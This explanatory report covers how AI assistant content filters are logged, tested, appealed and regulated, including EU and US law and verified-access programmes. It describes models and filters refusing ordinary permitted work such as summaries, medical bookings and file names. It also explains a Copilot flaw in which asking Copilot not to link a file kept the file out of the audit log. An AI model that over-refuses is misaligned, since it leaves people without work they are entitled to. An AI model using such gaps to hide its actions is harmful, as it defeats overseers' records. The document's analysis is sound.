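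Customers can also test such a rule before enforcing it. In late 2025 Microsoft began providing a default data-protection policy for Copilot in simulation mode, which records what the policy would have blocked without blocking it (Microsoft, 2025). A similar mode for the content filters would let a law firm count false alarms on its own case files before the filters blocked any lawyer's summaries.

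### What Google Workspace records

Google's log of Gemini's use in its office software is less detailed. *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* describes a single kind of event, "feature_utilization", which records the action, the program, the type of use and the part of the interface where it began. The page lists more than 100 actions, including proofreading and summarising a thread, but none for a refusal. The administrator sees that a particular person "used Gen AI" in a particular program. In August 2026 the Japanese version of the page still listed only this event.

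Administrators can set up alerts based on the log, according to Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events*, but not for blocked requests, because the log has no event for them.

Two other logs record what Gemini reads. Google (2024) announced that the Drive log gets an entry for each file Gemini opens to answer a question, and Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) describes a similar entry for email. These entries would not have helped the office manager whose summary left out one supplier's price increase. Gemini has to read an email to find a suspicious link in it, so the log might show that it opened all five emails when the summary used only four.

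The manager's administrator couldn't look up the conversation either. Vault, Google's tool for keeping records for legal cases, stores conversations from the separate Gemini app, and since June 2026 administrators have been able to preserve them even if the user deletes them. According to Google (2026), Vault doesn't do this for Gemini features inside other programs, such as "Help me write" in Gmail and Docs, so the record is weakest where Gemini is part of a basic utility. The employee may know more than the administrator, because Google displays a notice when it excludes some of the material or blocks all of it.

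Like Microsoft, Google provides fuller records for a customer's own rules than for Google's. A customer can stop Gemini from using files that contain, for example, social security numbers, and Google logs each block. With the "audit only" setting, Google logs the match but lets Gemini use the file.

Suppliers have a reason to record less about their filters, since a detailed log could show an attacker which wording gets through. But an administrator at a hospital or law firm is rarely the attacker, and suppliers could make the log much less useful for probing a filter by publishing entries a day late or as weekly totals.

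### What developers receive

Developers who call a model directly through its API (the interface for other programs) can find out more. Azure's responses include a severity rating for each category and show whether the filter acted, even when the text passes, as a sample from Microsoft shows. A customer who stores these ratings can work out how many more answers a stricter setting would have blocked.

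Anthropic's responses include a refusal's category, usually with a short explanation, and list every model that attempted the request. The list is especially useful when a later request goes straight to the fallback model, because that response has no marker for the switch. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger four of its five named categories, so customers can learn from the category which rule the classifier applied, but not whether the request was harmful.

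According to Anthropic's billing guide for Fable 5, the model's own refusals have the same stop reason as classifier blocks when they don't arrive as ordinary text. A developer who counts that stop reason may be mixing the two, unless the log also records the category.

Many customers blame the filter for refusals because it is the part they can adjust. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, complained of refusals in a medical booking app and a job portal after setting the violence and self-harm filters to block as little as possible. The model probably wrote these refusals, because they were polite sentences and Azure returns an error code when it blocks a prompt. If so, the filter's records would have shown nothing wrong.

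OpenAI provides alerts for agents that may be about to do something unintended, such as destroying data. Each alert includes the model, a request number and a reason, but OpenAI derives the reason from the type of alert, so the customer learns little more from it. OpenAI says the alert's "request_paused" field doesn't confirm that the response stopped, so the customer can't be sure from the alert that the safeguard worked.

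### The files that Copilot left out of the log

These records are useful only if they are complete. In July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security-training company Pistachio, was developing software that used Copilot's audit entries when he noticed that some didn't mention the file Copilot had summarised. He found that asking Copilot not to link to the file was enough to cause this, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

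Copilot can open only files that the user already has permission to read, so the flaw did not give anyone new access. But an employee about to join a competitor could use it to read confidential files without leaving the usual trace. The trace could also go missing by accident, which is how Korman found the flaw.

Korman reported the problem on 4 July. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, but Microsoft still stated on its tracking page that its staff were trying to reproduce the problem. Microsoft scheduled the full repair for 17 August. Another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already described the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to Heise's *AI assistant*.

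Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. It also declined to give the flaw a CVE number, which would have listed it in the public catalogue of security flaws. It first explained that it assigns these numbers when customers have to act, and this repair would be automatic. Korman pointed to Microsoft's published policy of assigning numbers to critical cloud flaws even when customers have nothing to do. Microsoft replied that it had rated this flaw "important", one level below critical. Korman accepted that this was consistent with the policy but thought the policy was wrong.

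Customers needed to know that their older logs might be incomplete, even though they had nothing to install. A hospital that relies on the log to show who opened patient records can't correct gaps it doesn't know about. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classes the flaw as an AI incident but notes that nobody had reported direct harm.

The flaw also affects what the log can show about filters. Microsoft stores the fields for policy blocks and hidden instructions in each file's entry. If a file's entry was missing, those fields were presumably missing too.

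Office 365 for IT Pros tested the repair by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and this time the log named the files. Any customer can run a similar test by doing something harmless with a known result and checking that the log contains it. Repeating the test is useful because a repaired log can fail again. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Microsoft's tool for building agents was not recording some administrative actions, including changes to the logging settings. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but logging for two of the four kinds of event later became unreliable again and was still unreliable in March 2026.

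### Testing a filter from outside

People who can't see a filter's logs can send it harmless material and count the blocks, as the tester of Fable 5 did with exam questions. If a filter blocks none of n independent inputs, its true block rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The Fable 5 tester saw no blocks on 60 questions in four subjects, so the true rate on questions of that kind could be as high as 5 per cent. Showing that a filter blocks fewer than one in 1,000 harmless inputs would take about 3,000 inputs with no blocks.

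Testers can also send a filter pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. In an invented example, a tester submits 200 pairs of sentences that are identical except that one mentions Gaza and the other Geneva. The filter treats both sentences alike in 188 pairs. In the other 12, it blocks only the Gaza version 11 times and only the Geneva version once. If the name made no difference, the Gaza version would be the one blocked in at least 11 of those 12 pairs only about three times in 1,000. The journalists who compared Google searches about Trump and Biden had too few pairs for such a calculation.

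Outsiders can also examine the software on their own computers. Dolan-Gavitt could recover Copilot's word list because GitHub had included it in the program that users installed. Most newer filters run on the supplier's servers, where outsiders can't inspect them, but details sometimes reach the user's machine, which is how ChatGPT users found the name of OpenAI's undisclosed safety model.

Whichever method testers use, they measure the filter only as it was on the day of the test. When Anthropic revised its biology classifier in August, the June results for Fable 5 became out of date, though the model's name stayed the same. Testers can partly address this by sending the same inputs every week and recording the date and the name of the model that answered. A sudden jump in the results then shows that something changed, but doesn't identify the change.

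Results from one product may not apply to another either. OpenAI, for example, uses different cybersecurity safeguards for its API and for Codex. Testing can also change the results. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), repeated flags can lead OpenAI to send all of an account's requests to a weaker model. Someone who tests 500 borderline prompts from one account may get worse answers to the last 100 because earlier prompts were flagged.

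Suppliers' contracts also limit testing. They usually allow ordinary harmless prompts but commonly forbid reverse engineering, attempts to get around safeguards and some kinds of automated access. A researcher who takes a program apart to find its filter may lose the account needed for the research.

Cloud storage scanning is the hardest to test. Nobody can lawfully upload real abuse images to see whether a company detects them, and a tester could lose an account if the classifier wrongly flags an innocent photograph. Outsiders therefore know much less about these scanners than about the filters that refuse to rewrite a paragraph.

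### What transparency reports count

For storage, outsiders depend mostly on *transparency reports*, in which companies publish figures on how they enforce their rules. Google's report on child sexual abuse material gives the number of reports it sent to NCMEC and the number of accounts it restricted or disabled. NCMEC also publishes how many reports it receives from each company, so outsiders can check the number of reports against a second source.

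The figures don't measure accuracy. Google presumably counted Mark Russo, and the two fathers who had photographed their sons for doctors, the same way it counted people who trade abuse images. A rise in disabled accounts could mean that Google found more offenders or that it made more mistakes.

Companies can publish more than this. YouTube, which Google owns, reports how many video removals uploaders appealed and how many videos it reinstated. These numbers understate the errors, because many people don't appeal and a reviewer can repeat the original mistake. Google rejected appeals from Russo and from one of the fathers, so an error count based on successful appeals would have left out both closures.

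Reports of this kind also leave out most of what filters do in office software. They count removals, reports to police and suspensions, but not declined summaries or omitted emails.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain to users why they removed or restricted content, and to send a copy of each explanation to a public database run by the European Commission. Very large platforms began filing in 2023, and other platforms, except small firms, have had to comply since February 2024. The database holds billions of entries.

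Each entry gives the platform, the kind of restriction, the type of content and the law or company rule behind the decision. It also records whether software detected the content and whether it made the decision. That answers the first two questions better than most audit logs do. But companies must remove personal data and the entry doesn't include the content, so a reader can't judge whether the decision was right. The entry also has no field for a successful appeal.

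Only *online platforms*, meaning services that store users' material and spread it to the public at their request, have to file reports to the database. These include YouTube and app stores but not email or private messaging. Cloud storage generally doesn't count either, because public sharing is a minor part of the service. The database would therefore not normally include a closed Drive account, a quarantined email or a refused rewrite in a word processor.

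The act's yearly reporting requirement reaches further, since it also covers larger hosting services. The reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, and platforms must also report how many decisions they reversed after complaints. But companies have some freedom in how they measure errors, and an error rate based on successful appeals would have the same weakness as YouTube's figures.

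### A log entry that would answer all three questions

A supplier could build a much better record by combining fields that already exist in different products. Suppose a personnel manager asks an assistant to summarise five emails about an assault at work. The filter excludes the fourth email because it describes the injuries in detail, and an authorised colleague reviews the decision the next day. This table uses real fields with invented values.

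| Field | Value | Where the field exists | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreationTime | 4 December 2026, 09:14 | Microsoft 365 audit log | When it happened |
| request_id | req_5821 | OpenAI's safety alerts | Which request it was |
| action | summarize_thread | Google's Gemini log | What the user wanted |
| AccessedResources, with Status | Emails 1, 2, 3 and 5: success. Email 4: failure | Copilot audit log | Did a filter act? |
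| PolicyDetails | Policy "Default content filter", rule "Violence" | Copilot audit log | Under which rule? |
| violence | filtered: true, severity: medium | Azure's responses | Under which rule? |
| model | The name of the model that wrote the summary | Claude's responses | Did a fallback occur? |
| Reason | Override | Microsoft's data-protection log | Was it right? |
| Justification | "Witness statement in an open investigation" | Microsoft's data-protection log | Was it right? |

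The colleague adds the last two rows on 5 December, and the request number connects them to the original entry. The policy would also need a new identifier whenever the supplier changed the rule. Otherwise, two entries with the same name could describe different filters.

If the log showed 40 blocks in a month and staff had overridden 31, the customer would know that at least 31 were wrong in its own judgement, but not how many harmful emails the filter had missed. The log would also be sensitive, since this entry reveals that an email about a named employee describes violence. Microsoft says it already limits the sensitive parts of its data-protection log to people with a special permission, and the same restriction would suit these entries.

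Reviewing every block would take too much staff time in a large organisation, but reviewing a random sample of 50 a month would be manageable. The sample would estimate the share of wrong blocks to within about 14 percentage points, which would be enough to distinguish a filter that is usually right from one that is usually wrong.

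## What can a person do after a wrong block?

A log can show that a filter was wrong, but somebody still has to correct the mistake. Most people start with the supplier, which wrote the rule and runs the filter, and few try another route. The table lists the routes in roughly the order people try them.

| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | Reasons given | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
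| Retrying or rewording | The same filter | Seconds | A category at most | The answer, if the new wording passes |
| Feedback button | Nobody, for the individual case | No reply promised | None | Nothing |
| Appeal against a closed Google account | Google, at most twice | No published deadline | A notice of the closure | The account, if the appeal succeeds |
| Press attention | The supplier | Days to months | Sometimes a public statement | Sometimes the account |
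| EU dispute body | An outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform | Usually up to 90 days | A written decision | The post or account, if the platform agrees |
| Data-protection regulator | The regulator | News within three months, a decision often much later | A formal decision | More often information than files |
| Court | A judge | Months to years | A full judgment | Whatever the judge orders, if it still exists |

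### Asking the supplier again

Retrying is easy, but resending the same words rarely works. OpenAI suggests a narrower request that includes only the necessary context. For example, someone fixing a security flaw could ask for the repair and leave out details of the attack. OpenAI's extra checks on an account expire once its recent activity looks safe, but new risky-looking requests extend them. A researcher who keeps resending a legitimate question may therefore slow down their own unrelated work.

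A thumbs-down helps OpenAI improve its filters in general but does not immediately lift the checks on an account. For repeated mistakes, OpenAI asks users to send its support staff the exact message, the model, the time, the request number and a short, redacted description of the task, and to leave out sensitive information. This protects privacy, but when the blocked text is a witness statement, the support worker must judge the filter without seeing the words that triggered it.

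Anthropic offers a more specific review to organisations it has already approved for cybersecurity work. In a letter to one of them, Anthropic (2026) provided a form for reporting suspected false positives and said that staff would "review the specific block", but gave no deadline.

Appealing an account closure exposes the user to more scrutiny. Anyone who appeals a child-safety closure by Google agrees to let the company examine the account's data. The user can add information in a second appeal, and Google closes any further appeals. Google promises to reinstate the account if an appeal succeeds, but its published figures on abuse material include account closures but not successful appeals.

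Other appeal figures vary widely. According to the European Commission, users of online platforms in the EU challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. Anthropic reported banning about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3 per cent of those appealed. Neither percentage measures how often the original decisions were wrong. The gap between them also does not show that Anthropic's reviewers are harsher, because many of its bans probably hit accounts created in bulk for abuse, while the EU figure covers mainly posts and advertisements.

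### Paying for a refusal

Anthropic also charges for some requests to Claude that it blocks before any output, including those in biology, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. When a classifier in any category interrupts an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already written, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

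A customer whose blocked request falls back to a weaker model pays for both the refusal and the weaker model's answer. For example, at invented prices, a biologist who submits papers that cost $2 to process could pay $2 for the refusal and another $1 for the older model to read them and answer. Anthropic credits the part of the extra cost that arises because the second model cannot reuse the first one's stored work on the conversation. It does not mention a refund if the classifier was wrong.

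Anthropic charges for early blocks only in the categories with its lowest false positive rates, but this may protect biologists less than it appears to. Anthropic says its Fable models block a large fraction of *dual-use* biology questions, which could serve either research or harm, and it doesn't recommend the models for professional drug development. If Anthropic counts these blocks as correct, a vaccine researcher could be charged for many refusals that don't raise the false positive rate.

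### Verified access for professionals

Because a classifier can't tell an attacker's request from a hired security tester's by the text alone, suppliers have begun to check who is asking instead. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most cybersecurity work but still help with secure programming. Since October 2026, professionals have been able to apply for three levels of looser filtering, under terms set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

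| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

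Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also warns that approved users may still be wrongly blocked.

The process can be quick. In September 2026 a classifier interrupted Sebastian van de Meer, a German security blogger, during a coding session. Van de Meer applied to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which required a photo ID, a description of the work and evidence that others could check, such as the blog itself. Anthropic approved the application, and van de Meer published an account, *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), on the day of the block. But the programme did not cover Opus 5.5, the model that had stopped, until ten days later. Van de Meer thought the barrier was right and would have worried more without it.

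The access rules don't suit freelancers who test clients' systems for a living. Individuals can get only Defense Access, which covers work on their own systems and independent searches for flaws, but not break-in tests or work for clients. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work, so an expert working alone can't qualify that way. Users of Claude's free plan can't apply.

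Most participants also have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can watch for misuse. A firm that has promised its clients confidentiality may find this harder to accept than the original block.

OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and widened it in April 2026 to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). TestingCatalog reported that individuals applied through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff, and that the most permissive level went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The application form, now called *Request Daybreak Access*, asks for extra identification and details of professional use. On the form, OpenAI acknowledges that these checks will not prevent all misuse. Approved staff in workspaces managed by an organisation can't extend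 their access to customers.

Life scientists need an institution's backing. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program admits organisations that do legitimate research, for their internal work, and is one of the routes to its strongest biology model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that already have a service agreement, which request an application from their account representative. OpenAI's terms limit its biology programme to research that an institution has authorised, which can include supervised scientific education. A student could therefore benefit through a university, but a retired virologist or a patient reading about a rare disease could not.

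None of these programmes helps someone whose text is sensitive because it is personal. Anthropic's cyber approval changes only the cyber filters. A survivor writing a police statement or a novelist writing about a murder has no professional status to prove, and a passport cannot show whether a diary is true. Identity checks make sense where a wrong answer could help someone attack a hospital, but for a diary the supplier would collect more private information to prevent very little harm.

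### Publicity

Some people get a decision reversed by making it public. Google rejected two appeals from Mark Russo but restored his account after journalists asked about it. In December 2025, Apple locked the account of Paris Buttfield-Addison, an Australian author of programming books, after he redeemed a gift card. Apple restored it within about a week of his blog post about the lock. The lock came from a fraud check rather than a content filter, but both users had the same trouble getting anyone to reconsider.

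Publicity doesn't always get an account restored. Mark, the father who had photographed his son for a doctor, did not get his Google account back even after the New York Times told his story. The police had a copy of the account's contents on a thumb drive, and Mark was trying to get his data from them.

Publicity also works better for people with an interesting story and no reason to hide it. A user accused of storing abuse images may prefer losing 14 years of email to having the accusation published with their name.

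### Which European rights cover private storage

The strongest rights under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply only to online platforms, a category that generally excludes private cloud storage. Such storage still counts as a *hosting service*, a wider category with fewer duties to users.

| Duty under the DSA | Private storage | Online platform |
|---|---|---|
| State the rules in the terms, and apply them proportionately (Article 14) | Yes | Yes |
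| Give the user a specific statement of reasons (Article 17) | Yes | Yes |
| Run a free complaint system, with staff supervising decisions (Article 20) | No | Yes, except small firms |
| Take part in outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | No | Yes, except small firms |

The statement of reasons must give the facts the company relied on, the law or contract term it applied, whether it used automated means, and how the user can challenge the decision. Google must therefore explain to an EU user why it closed their Drive account. The DSA does not require Google to offer an appeal, but it offers one voluntarily.

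The DSA is less clear about whether email companies must give a statement of reasons. Its preamble lists interpersonal communication among services that only transmit information, which don't have to give one, but an email company also stores the mailbox. In any case, companies don't have to explain the removal of deceptive bulk advertising.

The outside bodies are useful for the disputes they cover. According to the Commission, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. Platforms pay most of the cost, and users pay little or nothing.

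National regulators accept complaints about any of these duties, but they mostly investigate systems rather than rule on individual accounts. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that the appeal systems of Facebook and Instagram did not let users submit explanations or evidence. Such a finding could help later users, but it doesn't restore a particular account.

The Amsterdam District Court enforced the duty to give reasons in July 2024. X had hidden the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher in technology law, from some search results in October 2023 after he criticised the EU's plans for scanning messages. X eventually explained that its systems had linked a post to child sexual exploitation. The court found that X had broken its contract and had not given a proper statement of reasons. The case resembles a silent block, because Mekić learned of the restriction only when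 others couldn't find him.

### Decisions made by software

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may still make such decisions when, for example, a contract requires it, but they must let the person get human review, give their side and contest the result.

Closing someone's main account could easily be significant enough. The harder condition to meet is that the decision was based on automated processing alone. Google's human review of newly identified images would normally take those cases outside Article 22. Someone who lost an account over a match with a known image would have a better argument, because a person may never have checked the match.

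A token human review isn't enough to avoid the rule. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court described the human involvement in Uber's dismissal of some drivers as little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if others rely heavily on it. A reviewer who confirms whatever a classifier flags may therefore not count as human involvement.

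In a second ruling on Mekić, the Amsterdam court treated X's restriction as an automated decision under Article 22. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, in a form the person can understand. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

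UK law is now looser. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as they tell the person, hear their objections and provide human review on request. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Since June 2026, organisations must also acknowledge a data-protection complaint within 30 days.

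Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a service where users can encounter each other's content must accept complaints from people whose content it removed, or whose accounts it suspended, because it considered the material illegal. This duty can apply to cloud storage with shared folders, so British users may have a right to complain that the DSA doesn't give people in the EU. The act exempts email, and the regulator, Ofcom, doesn't decide individual complaints.

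### The protection US law gives providers

In the US, by contrast, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a provider that restricts, in good faith, material it considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable", even if its judgment is wrong. A separate law protects companies that report suspected child abuse images, unless they commit intentional misconduct or act with malice or recklessness.

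The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022, complaining that Gmail sent its fundraising messages to spam at the end of each month. The case tested whether Section 230 protects email filtering. A federal judge in California ruled in August 2023 that the committee had not plausibly shown bad faith, and dismissed an amended complaint for good in July 2024. In August 2025 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission warned Google that partisan spam filtering might break consumer-protection law.

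The protection has limits. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that it doesn't cover a security company that blocks a rival's software to suppress competition. The same court ruled in June 2024, in *Calise v. Meta*, that users could sue a company for breaking its own promises. But a supplier's terms usually promise little. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), for instance, lets the company throttle, suspend or end access if it suspects a violation.

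Cost stops most people earlier. Mark decided against suing Google after learning that a lawsuit would cost about $7,000. Delay is the other problem, because the data may be deleted before a court rules. Neel Shukla, an engineer in India, lost his Google account in 2023 over a photograph of his grandmother bathing him as a child. In March 2024, when Shukla expected Google to delete his data within weeks, the Gujarat High Court called on the company to respond.

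### Whether these rights reach a refused summary

Suppose someone in Dublin pays for a word processor and asks its assistant to shorten a description of an assault. The assistant refuses, but the document stays in place and the user's account remains open.

Article 17 of the DSA probably doesn't apply to a refusal to summarize a document. It covers restrictions on material the user supplied and on the user's access to the service. The document is as visible as before, and the software, not the user, would have produced the summary. The user could call the refusal a partial suspension of the service, but that wording fits the loss of a feature better than one declined request. If the software had deleted the document or locked the user out of it, the company would have to give the user reasons.

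The GDPR's rule on automated decisions fails for a different reason, since a refused summary seldom has a significant effect on the user. But it could have one on someone else. If a personnel department uses an assistant to shorten 200 job applications, and the filter drops one that mentions a past assault, the applicant may lose a job. The applicant would then have a claim against the employer, though the employee who requested the summaries would not.

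The ordinary right to see one's data has no such threshold. If a supplier recorded the refusal and linked it to the user, the user can ask for that record and should get an answer within a month, or within three for complex requests. The record could show which category the filter assigned. An employee would usually have to ask the employer, which controls the data.

EU consumer law may offer more. A 2019 directive requires digital services to do what the contract says and what people can reasonably expect of that kind of service. If they don't, the seller has to fix the problem, and failing that the customer can get a lower price or end the contract. General terms aren't enough to exclude an expected feature. The seller must point out the specific shortcoming at the time of sale, and the customer must accept it separately. A buyer could argue that an editor advertised as able to summarise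 documents should be able to summarise one about an assault. The seller would reply that nobody reasonably expects an AI feature to accept every text. The buyer would have a weak case after one refusal and a stronger one if the editor regularly refused ordinary documents, although the argument is largely untested.

US users would have few grounds for a claim. They would have to find a contractual promise to process the text, and without one the supplier would not need Section 230 to defend itself. Businesses in Europe would also have to rely on their contracts, because the consumer directive does not protect them. A law firm that wants its software assistant to summarise violent witness statements would do better to negotiate that before signing.

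## Who should set the rules for a basic utility?

Suppliers, customers and civil-liberties groups disagree about who should decide the rules, and Microsoft, Apple and Anthropic divide the decision differently in their own products. A law firm that negotiates how its software treats violent witness statements has some say over the supplier's rules, but most people who use the same software have none.

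### What only the supplier can see

Suppose an attacker wants to break into a hospital and has stolen logins to the same AI model from four companies. The attacker uses the first to list the hospital's public servers, the second to look up flaws in their software, the third to write code that tests one flaw, and the fourth to draft an email that will fool the staff. Each company would find only one request, which its own employees might have made. Only the company that runs the model could notice that the four requests are connected.

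Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports thefts of business customers' credentials and misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days, because software can't connect requests if it discards each one immediately.

Suppliers also have a fair claim to set the limits because they tend to be blamed for the consequences. When ChatGPT produced a false claim that Brian Hood had been convicted of bribery, Hood threatened to sue OpenAI, not the people who had asked about him. When Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the US government restricted the model.

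Many business customers accepted the need for monitoring but not the storage of their data. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that Anthropic announced a change on 1 September 2026 after they raised concerns. Customers would be able to keep the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems would still search it for signs of serious misuse, but would send any flags to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee would need to look. The Stack reported that monitoring remained compulsory and that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

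Anthropic gave up custody of the data and human review of the flags, but it still controls the rules. The new options don't change how the model behaves, so a bank can dismiss a false alarm but can't make the model answer a request that a classifier has blocked.

The change also slightly weakens Anthropic's own argument. If only the bank's staff see a flag, nobody at Anthropic can connect it with a flag at a hospital. The automated systems might still connect the two, but Anthropic does not say in the announcement whether they compare data across customers.

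### What the customer knows

Some customers need material that a general-purpose filter blocks. In *Ignite 2025*, an announcement of new Copilot features, Summers (2025) reports that first responders and healthcare providers told Microsoft its filters blocked content their staff had to work with. An ambulance service that wants a summary of its calls about suicide attempts needs the summary to describe those attempts. Its managers understand this need better than a supplier that writes one set of rules for ambulance services, schools and shops.

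The customer may also be the only party allowed to check a filter's decision. Companies in regulated industries told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so their own people have to review any flags. If judging a block requires reading the document, the supplier may be unable to find out whether its filter was right.

The US defence department took the customer's side furthest when, in early 2026, it demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but relaxed some other safeguards at about the same time to stay competitive, according to Forrester's *Anthropic Doubles Down On Agentic For The Enterprise*. The department argued that contractors should not add their own limits to what the law allows the military to do.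 Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, and that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without people involved. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The department and Anthropic were arguing about contract terms, not a filter, and a weapon is not a basic utility. But surveillance can consist largely of ordinary office tasks, such as searching, sorting and summarising records. The department surely knew its own work better than Anthropic did, though knowing the work does not entitle a customer to decide for the people under surveillance, who would be neither the supplier nor the customer.

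An organization's interests as a customer can also conflict with those of its staff. Microsoft was acting as an employer when it held back its employees' emails about Gaza. Someone who buys a word processor for private use has no administrator to make exceptions.

### Services that don't judge content

In 2022 Matthew Prince and Alissa Starzak of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, explained why it would not withdraw its security services from sites it found despicable by comparing it to a telephone company, which doesn't cut off a customer for saying something hateful. Cloudflare had dropped two such sites in earlier years, and authoritarian governments had then cited its reasons when they demanded that it drop human-rights groups. Corynne McSherry and Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, argued in the same year that infrastructure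 companies should stay out of policing content altogether, because they know little about the context and can often only take down a whole site, while a social network can remove a single post.

The same idea underlies network neutrality, the principle that internet access providers should carry all lawful traffic on equal terms. The EU has required this since 2016, but a US appeals court struck down the American rules in January 2025. End-to-end encryption goes further by preventing a company from reading messages, so it can't judge their content. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in 2023 that Signal would leave the UK rather than weaken its encryption.

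Some software developers make a similar claim about AI tools. One complained on Apple's developer forum that Apple's filter rejected the file name "F_SEEL_SEX1S.wav", which refers to the SEX1S, a microphone made by sE Electronics. The developer added that people should have the right to process their own files even if a name really were about sex. The argument is strong for a tool that sorts sound recordings, because a file name can't hurt its owner.

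A language model can't be neutral in the way an encrypted message service is, since it has to read a text to summarise it. Running the model on the user's own device keeps the text private but doesn't make the model neutral. Apple's on-device model doesn't need to send the text to Apple, but Apple still supplies it with guardrails. People who want something closer to a neutral editor can run a freely downloadable model themselves, though some of those often refuse too, as the test on Swiss court judgments showed.

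Few services stay completely neutral. Within days of publishing its policy, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment, because Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, believed there was an immediate threat to people's lives. An email service that delivered everything would soon be useless because of spam. Defenders of neutrality can reply that recipients should control the spam filter. That is a good answer for spam, but it doesn't help the victim of a crime described in other people's messages.

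### Filtering with notice, reasons and appeal

Other campaigners accept that companies will filter content and focus on how they do it. In 2018 several civil-liberties organisations and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, which call on companies to publish the number of posts they remove and accounts they suspend. The Principles also call on companies to tell each affected user which material broke which rule and how it was detected, to let users appeal to a person who did not make the first decision, and to explain the result. A 2021 revision added that companies should rely on automated removal only if they have enough confidence in its accuracy.

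Apple, Google and GitHub all endorsed the principles, which were written mainly for online platforms, but these companies' writing and coding tools fall well short of them. GitHub stored its list of blocked words in a form people couldn't read, and Apple's message about "this type of content" doesn't identify the type. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, the developer whose journal entry about a violent crime set off Apple's filter asked for an option to configure the filter and a more specific error message, "so we are not guessing".

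When software refuses an edit, it could easily tell the user and give reasons, but an appeal would work less well. A decision next week would not help a worker who needs a summary for a meeting this afternoon. The supplier's reviewer would also have to read the document, even if it is confidential. Letting an authorised colleague override the refusal would be faster and more private, although it would give the customer part of the decision.

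This kind of appeal also tests only whether the company applied its rule correctly. The manga artist Masahiro Itosugi lost a Google account, and might have lost it even with a clear notice and a careful human review, because Google prohibits some drawings that are legal in Japan.

### Microsoft's switch for harmful content

Microsoft's answer to the ambulance service's problem is a feature that divides the decision among the supplier, the administrator and the user. It is off by default. The feature requires a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and reached customers in late September 2025, according to Cloudscout's *New admin policy for harmful content access in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

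The administrator chooses who can turn off harmful content protection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft advises including only people whose work requires it, such as investigators and social workers. These users see a "Harmful content protection" switch in a menu in Copilot Chat. If one of them turns it off, Copilot displays a note saying so, according to Asböck's *Admins can configure harmful content protection in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The user can't turn it back on in that conversation, but every new conversation starts with it on.

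The filter turns back on in each new conversation, so it can't stay off because somebody forgot about it. But a paralegal who opens a separate conversation for each of 60 case files has to turn it off 60 times.

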